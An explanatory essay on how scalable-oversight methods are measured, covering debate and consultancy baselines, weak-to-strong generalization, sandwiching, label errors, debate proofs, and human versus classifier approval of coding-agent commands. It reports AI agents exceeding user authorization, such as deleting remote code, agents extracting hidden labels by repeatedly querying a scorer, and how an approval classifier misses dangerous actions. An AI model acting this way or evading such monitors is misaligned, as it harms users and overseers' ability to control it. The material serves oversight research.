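Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use this to object to measuring oversight by judge accuracy at all. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI system chooses any answer and the judge believes it with complete certainty. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. They conclude that OpenTrust would beat any oversight method that pairs a weak judge with a strong model, even though it provides no oversight.

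An unaided judge has less information than the judge of a debate, and it isn't clear how to adjust for the information or intelligence that a procedure provides. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. Ordinary consultancy was meant to reduce the problem, but they argue that beating it shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

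They propose to measure how much an AI system gains by being truthful. Treat the system as an agent whose score is the logarithm of the judge's belief in the answer it argued for. Then run the procedure twice on the same question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up believing it with probability p(true). In the other the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up believing that one with probability p(false). The agent score difference is

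log p(true) − log p(false).

In their example, the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The difference in log probability is log(0.8) − log(0.6) = log(1.333), or about 0.29 using natural logarithms. This is positive, so the agent does better by telling the truth. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs.

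The example also shows that the agent score difference doesn't reflect how often the agent tells the truth. This judge sides with every agent, so judge accuracy would be 50% if the agent tossed a coin and 90% if it told the truth nine times in ten, but the agent score difference would be 0.29 in both cases. Despite its accuracy, OpenTrust has a difference of log(1) − log(1) = 0, because a lying agent scores as well as a truthful one.

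Debate is a special case because, when two identical debaters write simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent. The judge's belief in the false answer is therefore 1 minus its belief in the true one, and the agent score difference becomes another measure of the judge's performance. For example, a belief of 0.8 in the true answer would give a difference of log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

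For a single consultant, the difference is positive on exactly the questions where Roger's condition holds. Even if the average is positive, lying could still be the better strategy on some questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should also examine the worst case, since one piece of undetected vulnerable code could be enough to cause a disaster.

Their own experiment was small, with 100 school mathematics questions, one judge model (GPT-4o-mini) and three agent models, two of which they ran both with and without a calculator. They reported a squared-error version of the score, with a maximum of 2. The four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The unaided judge scored 1.24, a single one-sided argument 1.23, and the four forms of consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37.

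Debate thus beat consultancy by more than 1 point and the unaided judge by less than 0.2. Most of the truth's advantage was present before any agent had argued. The researchers think consultancy did so badly because the judge could question the consultant, which gave the consultant more chances to manipulate. That may be right, but the experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of the consultants' different prompt, which told them to answer questions "with the sole goal of convincing" the judge.

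The agent score difference is useful for deciding what to train on, where the goal is to give the model an incentive to be truthful. It is less useful to a company that wants to know how many wrong answers its reviewers will miss, because that depends on how often the system is wrong now, which the measure excludes by design. Both figures also come from today's models, which lie mainly when instructed to.

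### A critic who may agree

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline, in which one model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its own solution. Their version of debate adds a second copy of the model as a critic, which may agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The experimenters don't assign anyone an answer to defend, and the judge sees the whole problem and solution.

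The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce a grid of coloured cells. A program was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution was correct if it matched the answer grid exactly.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct, close to the solve rate of the strongest coding model in the experiment, and a judge approves all 100. The judge's accuracy is 74%, but its macro-F1 is only about 43%. The F1 for "correct" is about 85%, and the F1 for "incorrect" is zero because the judge never catches a wrong solution. Penalizing excessive approval matters here because hearing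 only from the proposer made judges more inclined to agree.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Debate's gain over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
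| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The study used few puzzles, so its estimates of the gains on them are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and from 6 to 26 for Claude. On the two pairings with no significant effect, the study could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, it reduced the error that matters more for training, which is approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

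Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated success from failure. The critic has to be better at classifying solutions than the judge is without the criticism, and the judge has to treat the criticism as a claim to check. The judges in the last two rows mostly summarized the critic instead. All five stronger models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage wasn't enough by itself.

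*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. One programming task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when every other node is attached directly to the root. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and suggested a case to try. The judge then checked n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total can't be below 5, and rejected the program.

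In the failed example, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, although the program contained no such rule. The judge confidently dismissed the objection.

Five pairings are too few to do more than suggest such an explanation. Both conditions failed in the two null cases, so these results don't show whether the failure of one alone would have stopped debate from working. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of pairings limits the evidence, and they recommend testing both conditions on a labelled sample before relying on debate.

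#### One criticism does the work

Removing every speech after the critic's opening made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. One solution, one independent criticism and one verdict are therefore an alternative to full debate that uses less compute for labelling solutions. The experiment did not test whether later rounds would help in training debaters.

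An even simpler alternative, for someone who trusted the critic, would be to take its verdict and skip the judge. In the successful pairings, judges who had heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. The judge is there in case the critic can't be trusted, but nobody in this experiment told the critics to mislead.

#### The prompt that held the baseline down

The 14.0-point gain on the first coding pairing depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, demand a concrete failing input before calling a solution wrong, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts without these four instructions, and also with the larger Qwen model as judge.

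| Judge and prompt | Open consultancy | Debate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The simpler prompt cut the gap nearly in half because open consultancy's score rose by 8 points while debate's barely changed. With the first prompt, the judge had wrongly rejected many good solutions when it heard from the proposer alone. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the baseline's score. Elasky and colleagues report this and consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate.

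Neither puzzle pairing was rerun with the simpler prompt, so the 14.0 and 15.7 points there could be too high for the same reason. On the gpt-oss pairing, though, the simpler prompt lowered the scores for both debate and the baseline, partly because the judge more often returned badly formatted verdicts, and debate still showed no significant gain.

Using a larger judge was also a strong alternative. With the original prompt and only the problem and solution, the smaller judge scored 0.661 and the larger one 0.801. Adding a single criticism raised the smaller judge's score to 0.846, so switching to the larger judge achieved about three quarters of that improvement without a critic. This option is open to a company that chose the weaker judge to save money, but not to one that doesn't trust the larger model.

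Errors in the answer key can also distort the measured effect of debate. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to raise judges' approval rate for wrong solutions to 90%, from 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this result to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, but the solution failed the test. They found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

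### Giving consultancy a second speaker

Debate gives the judge more material than consultancy, and that material takes more compute to generate. An equal-compute comparison gives both methods the same amount of model use, so neither can win merely by using more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduces two stronger forms of consultancy that help separate the effect of debate itself from the effect of the extra material.

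They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY questions before a judge who couldn't see the story. They trained a separate copy as a consultant. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted to give realistic probabilities, because the untrained version agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. They then compared four procedures:

- In single consultancy, the usual coin-toss version, judges were right 68% of the time.
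- In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately evaluates a case for each answer, and the researchers average the two results. Accuracy was 72%.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Accuracy was 75%.
- In debate, each side can also read and answer the other's opening speech. Accuracy was 77%.

Debate beat the usual baseline by 9 points, but it beat double consultancy, which uses the same number of speeches, by only 2. Reading a case for each answer accounted for 4 of the 9 points, and reading the cases side by side accounted for another 3. We can't credit all of the last 2 points to rebuttal, because the debaters and consultants were also trained differently. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which the debaters can't reply to each other.

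This is a problem for the original case for debate, which relied on refutation. The other experiments had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found none between two and four, and Elasky and colleagues could drop the later speeches without loss. One possible reply is that the questions were too easy. In the original theory, extra turns matter for problems more complex than school mathematics. A short quotation can also settle many reading questions without cross-examination.

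Debate's effect on training is a better argument for it. In the study by Arnesen and colleagues, judges became 4 points more accurate as the debaters were trained to win (p < 10⁻⁶). Training the consultants to persuade brought no such improvement. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' methods also worked much more reliably than the consultants' on a second, untrained judge. A comparison of finished transcripts can miss this benefit, because training against an opponent may discourage bad arguments even if the opponent's rebuttals change few verdicts afterwards. These results come from one kind of question and one small model.

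Elasky and colleagues tried a different double consultancy on their coding problems. Two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution without seeing the other's, and the judge labelled both. Compared with one consultant, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which could have been chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one. A second consultant did not substitute for a critic, so extra computation alone doesn't explain debate's gain on the larger pairing. They call these runs preliminary and have not repeated them on the puzzles. Another equal-compute comparison would give the critic's compute to the judge, for instance by taking the majority of several independent verdicts.

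### Debate without a judge

A separate line of research compares multi-agent debate with majority voting, and readers can easily mistake its results for evidence about oversight. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, then usually vote. There is no judge, and no model has to defend an assigned answer. The aim is to get better answers from a group of models, not to check the models. If a dishonest model gave the same wrong answer every time, a vote among its copies would select that answer.

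Still, this literature shows why equal-compute baselines matter. A group of models can outperform a single model simply because it makes several attempts. *Debate or Vote* (2025) measured the effect of multiple attempts separately from the effect of discussion. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over seven tests was 72.1% with one attempt and 76.9% with a majority vote among independent attempts. For a second model, it rose from 62.0% to 72.4%. Voting alone accounted for most of the improvement that earlier work had credited to debate.

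*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine responses, so the paper compared debate with a majority vote among nine independent responses from the same model. Debate had an advantage over a single agent but not over this vote. Discussion corrected more errors than it introduced, but nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange, and the vote was at least as efficient. Matching the number of responses still slightly favours debate, which uses more compute because agents in later rounds have to process a growing transcript.

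Other comparisons also found little or no benefit from debate. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting only slightly on average, as many wins and losses cancelled out. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with having each model review its own answer alone. Debate among identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as self-review and was never more accurate. Models often adopted the majority's answer uncritically, and some abandoned correct reasoning after reading their peers' responses.

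One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), which used GPT-4o to infer unstated attributes of products. With ten model calls each, two agents debating for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, a majority vote 86.7% and single inference 85.7%. Debate's 1.2-point lead over voting depended on how the debate was arranged. Versions with three to five agents and only two rounds scored between 85.2% and 86.8%, about the same as the vote or worse.

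## Using perfect labels and ideal play as an upper baseline

Researchers need an upper baseline, such as a model trained on correct answers or a panel of experts, to see how much better debate could still get. Debate also has to beat majority voting, a larger judge and a second consultant, but those comparisons don't show this. A judge who is right 76% of the time is far from the limit if perfect help would bring accuracy to 90%, but close to it if the questions are so ambiguous that nobody gets past 78%.

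### The share of a gap

"Performance gap recovered" combines both baselines in one number:

performance gap recovered = (method − lower baseline) / (upper baseline − lower baseline).

A method that matches the lower baseline scores 0, and one that matches the upper baseline scores 1, or 100%. A method that does worse than the lower baseline gets a negative score.

Suppose a method is 76% accurate and the upper baseline is 90%. If the lower baseline is guessing between two answers (50%), the method recovers 26 of 40 points, or 65% of the gap. If the lower baseline is an existing check that is right 70% of the time, the method recovers 6 of 20 points, or 30%. Both figures are correct, but a company that already has the 70% check should use the 30% figure.

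Changing the upper baseline matters just as much. With guessing as the lower baseline and 80% as the upper, the method recovers 87% of the gap. With perfect answers as the upper baseline, Khan and colleagues' debates with human judges recovered 70% of the gap when the lower baseline was unaided judges, but only 45% when it was consultancy.

The share of a gap that a method recovers also doesn't show how wide the gap is. Recovering 65% of a 40-point gap means 26 more right answers per hundred, while recovering 65% of a 4-point gap means fewer than three. Narrow gaps magnify noise too. If the baselines are 4 points apart, a 1-point error in the method's accuracy shifts the share by 25 percentage points. Readers therefore need the accuracies of the method and both baselines as well as the share.

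### Weak models in place of human supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined this measure for experiments at OpenAI. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model more capable than themselves, and they used a weak model as a stand-in for the people:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the lower baseline.
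2. They had the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct labels. Its accuracy is the upper baseline.

Weak-to-strong generalization happens when a larger model outperforms the smaller one that taught it. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 supervised by a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. That rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to more than 40% when the two models were close in size. The larger model usually recovered only about 10% when predicting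 which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that developers use in alignment training.

The larger models beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but on the preference task they made only about a tenth of the improvement that the upper baseline showed was possible. Without that baseline, these results would have looked like a success.

The lower baseline in these experiments is the small model's performance, which makes the method look better than a more realistic baseline would. Anyone who has the larger model could prompt it instead. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven language tasks, putting a few examples labelled by the small model into the prompt. For the largest models, prompting did about as well as ordinary training on the small model's labels, or better, but training with the confidence reward did better than both. The share of the gap recovered would be smaller if the prompted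 model were the lower baseline.

Correct labels can also leak into the method under test. When the researchers used those labels to stop training at the larger model's best score, the performance gap recovered on the language tasks rose by 15 percentage points. They called this cheating, since nobody supervising a superhuman model would have correct labels. In follow-up experiments by the research group EleutherAI, only one method, the confidence reward, showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

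### What recent studies put at each end

Several later papers keep the same lower and upper baselines. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the formula unchanged, and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) applies it to errors instead of accuracies. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of them, the strong model did worse than its weak teacher, so performance gap recovered was negative.

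*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used the measure as a target for AI agents doing alignment research. A score of 0 matched the weak teacher, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and a score of 1 matched a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters trained on correct labels. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

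That is nearly the whole gap, but the gap is between two small models on one task. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions. The researchers tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew.

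The agents also found a way to extract the correct labels. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, so an agent could change one answer, submit again, and learn from the new score which answer was right. Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely separate datasets.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used the same formula with different baselines. The lower baseline was a model before any corrective training, and the upper baseline was a perfect score on each safety benchmark. The paper took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure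 of success).

The 96% for reward hacking and the 0.97 for predicting preferences aren't on the same scale. Wen and colleagues' upper baseline is a score that a real model achieved, whereas Chen and colleagues' is a perfect benchmark score, which may be out of reach for a model of the size they used. If so, the 26% for sycophancy understates how close the method came to the best possible result. Chen and colleagues also found that the agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. That comparison matters more to someone choosing between agents and human researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

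### Sandwiching

Human experts can also serve as the upper baseline. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses tasks where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the final result. In Cotra's example, people who have no medical training and can't consult clinicians or textbooks try to make a language model give only sound medical advice.

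Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants first answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then answered different questions alone. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. The others were QuALITY reading questions with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the story. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to the study's accuracies.

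| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Gap recovered, from people alone | 55% | 63% |
| Gap recovered, from the best model alone | 40% | 37% |

No experts took part, so both upper baselines came from earlier work. The 90% for MMLU is a guess by the benchmark's creators at how a committee of specialists would do. The expert figure for QuALITY, 93.5%, is the accuracy of ordinary educated readers with no time limit, and reading the story takes 15 to 30 minutes. A company could hire such readers, so on this task the upper baseline is also a practical alternative to the assistant.

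The lower baseline is uncertain as well. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each task for doing far better alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), since sandwiching requires people who lack the skill in question. Including these two would have raised the accuracy of people working alone to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. They acknowledge that the exclusions make it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which real overseers of a superhuman system would never get.

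An answer key can reveal mistakes that participants can't see. On 84 MMLU questions, the participants' combined answers had 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, but only 81% were right. Some participants had accepted false claims from the model because it sounded confident.

### When the correct labels are wrong

People usually write the answer key, so it can contain mistakes. The "correct" labels in Burns and colleagues' preference task were human preferences, so their upper baseline there measured agreement with raters. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study also relied on labels from human raters. Automatic tests can be wrong too, as Elasky and colleagues found in more than half of the BigCodeBench tasks.

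The effect depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the key is wrong at random on a share e of two-answer questions. A method with a true accuracy of a will then appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the answer key is wrong (e = 10%), a flawless method scores 90%, and one that is really right 76% of the time scores about 71%. Measuring both baselines against the same faulty key leaves performance gap recovered unchanged, because the errors shrink its numerator and denominator by the same proportion. If researchers instead assume an upper baseline of 100%, the result is too low. With a lower baseline of 50%, the 76% method really recovers 52% of the gap to perfection but appears to recover only 42%.

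Systematic labeling mistakes do more damage than random ones. If raters prefer long answers whether or not those answers are right, a strong model trained on their labels will learn the same preference and score well when tested against those labels. This inflates the upper baseline, and a better method is marked wrong wherever it correctly disagrees with the raters. Having specialists recheck a sample of the labels would at least show how large this problem is.

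### Debate between perfect debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) provides another kind of upper baseline, a mathematical proof of what debate could achieve if both sides played perfectly. The proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one agent supplies an answer with evidence to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP. Letting an opponent reply allows the judge to settle a wider class of questions, and so does each further turn. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long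 it takes.

Counting the prime numbers below a billion shows how this works. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue. After about 30 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does only simple arithmetic and one primality test, but Alice cannot win with a false total.

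Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", because no deployed system meets the assumptions. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. Real models have limited computing power, and training may not find the best strategy. The theorem also assumes a judge who applies a fixed procedure without error, whereas people may cling to a false belief or lose track of the argument. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to test whether lying to a human judge is harder than refuting a lie.

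The theorem therefore doesn't predict what accuracy a debate between two of today's models will reach, so it provides no figure to put into the formula. Extra rounds of rebuttal failed to help real judges in several of the experiments above. Those results don't contradict the theorem, but the theorem is no reason to expect the next experiment to go better.

One experiment in the same paper comes close to perfect play. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that couldn't see the rest. They chose their pixels using an extensive search and full access to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge recognized 59.4% of digits. With six pixels from the debaters, the honest side won 74.4% of the time, or 88.9% if the liar had to name a false digit in advance. Requiring that commitment therefore added 14.5 points, even with almost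 ideal debaters. The 59.4% baseline used random pixels, so some of the gain over it may come from the judge seeing more informative pixels.

### What later proofs relax

In the original theory, an honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Their proofs also allow human judgments to vary at random, and the number of questions people must answer stays constant regardless of the task's length. For example, a person checking a long contract would read only a small, fixed number of sentences. However, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a careful person could check.

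Debaters could break an argument into parts as the debate proceeds instead of writing it all out, but a liar can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can use a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that some range must contain a factor. But he can't find out which without factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also arisen in experiments with people.

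*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. If one claim in ten is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can gain very little by disputing any of these estimates, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

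An honest Alice can lose under these rules if her argument depends on every detail. Her argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts barely affect the conclusion. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, most studies still support it even if a tenth of them all turn out to be flawed, but a long mathematical proof can fail because of one wrong step. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are fragile like this, which in a monitor would count as false alarms. For mathematical claims, the paper suggests computer-checked proofs instead.

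The guarantee also holds only on average. The rewards favour telling the truth over many questions, but the judge can still be wrong on any one of them. Three of the authors found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem and corrected it by changing the definition of stability. The corrected proof still treats human answers as the truth, and the paper leaves systematic human errors to future work.

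Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. They prove that a single untrusted model can be enough when changing a small share of the underlying human judgments wouldn't change the result. Intuitively, a model that lied about the result would have to falsify more than that share of the judgments, and spot checks would probably find some of the false ones. If changing the result took false answers to more than 1% of the questions, 300 random checks would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The protocols are more complicated than this, because the model must also prove that it asked the right questions. Spot checks cannot replace debate for every task, since a result that any single judgment could change would require checking them all.

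## Measuring human review as people actually do it

Spot checks work only if the people doing them judge correctly, and the proofs above assume that they do. Companies often assume the same of the people who review an AI system's actions, without measuring how many bad actions those reviewers approve.

Some of the best evidence about real reviewers comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Before running a risky command, many of these agents show an approval prompt, and the developer clicks to allow or refuse the command. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built automatic checks to replace this step. Whether these checks are an improvement depends on how many dangerous commands developers were refusing.

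### A classifier in place of the approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how a model can take over approvals in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, actions pass through a series of rules:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, without a check.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the developer can review them later.
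3. A classifier judges everything else, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The classifier is a language model with instructions to allow or block, and it makes a quick first pass before reasoning about anything suspicious.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the human.

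The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and an attacker can't reach it with instructions hidden in a web page. But the classifier also lacks some relevant facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

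Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions. These actions were "overeager", meaning that Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Earlier incidents of this kind at the company included deleting remote copies of code after misreading an instruction. The classifier let through 17% of the 52, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

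Anthropic wrote that whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode would be a substantial improvement for developers who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who approved every action carefully. Such careful reviewers may be rare, and neither comparison covers the ordinary developer, whose miss rate Anthropic did not yet have.

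The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample could not include any action that everybody overlooked.

### What an approval rate can't show

The March post reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and blamed approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after seeing too many. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That sounds damning, but an approval rate mixes three quantities. Let b be the base rate of dangerous commands, m the reviewer's miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

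approval rate = bm + (1 − b)(1 − f).

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well Anthropic's users catch dangerous commands, since Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine ones. If 3% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all commands, but so does a reviewer who refuses 3% at random and misses 97% of the dangerous ones.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of their oversight had shifted from approvals to interruptions, which a count of approval clicks doesn't include.

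Users' settings are better evidence that human review is often missing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set actions to be approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

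So in current practice, some people read the prompts, some click through them and some never see them. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch under these conditions, someone has to plant some and count how many are caught.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured how people actually review approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

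The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures also show how the two overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic reasonably attributes the decline to fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low score, because fresh testers already missed about 83%. Showing people fewer prompts might keep them closer to 17%, which is still far below 89%. The decline is less certain than the overall rate, because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the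 command late or whether its timing was random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have included more people who click quickly.

How far do these numbers apply to developers at work? Several features of the study pull in different directions.

The study probably understates what developers catch, because its testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt, and also knows things that a hired tester doesn't, such as which files belong to a colleague.

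However, the commands were blatant, while an overeager action in real work tends to look like sensible problem-solving, so developers may miss more of those than the testers missed here. Blatant commands are also easier for the classifier to catch, and Anthropic, which sells the product, chose the test. The post doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how closely they matched the dangers named in the classifier's instructions.

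The study gives no false-alarm rate for either side. The classifier probably didn't do better just by blocking more actions of every kind, since it had blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the March test on ordinary traffic.

Even if developers caught four times as much in their own projects as the testers did, they would catch 54% of blatant commands, still well below the classifier's rate. Current practice could also catch less than the testers did. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and reviewers catch 13.6% in the rest, it catches about 10%. A realistic version of prompt-by-prompt approval is therefore unlikely to beat the classifier on blatant commands. The study has no figures for reviewers or the classifier on subtler ones.

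### Other reviewers, other catch rates

Researchers who measured human review in other settings found much higher rates, and in one case a lower one.

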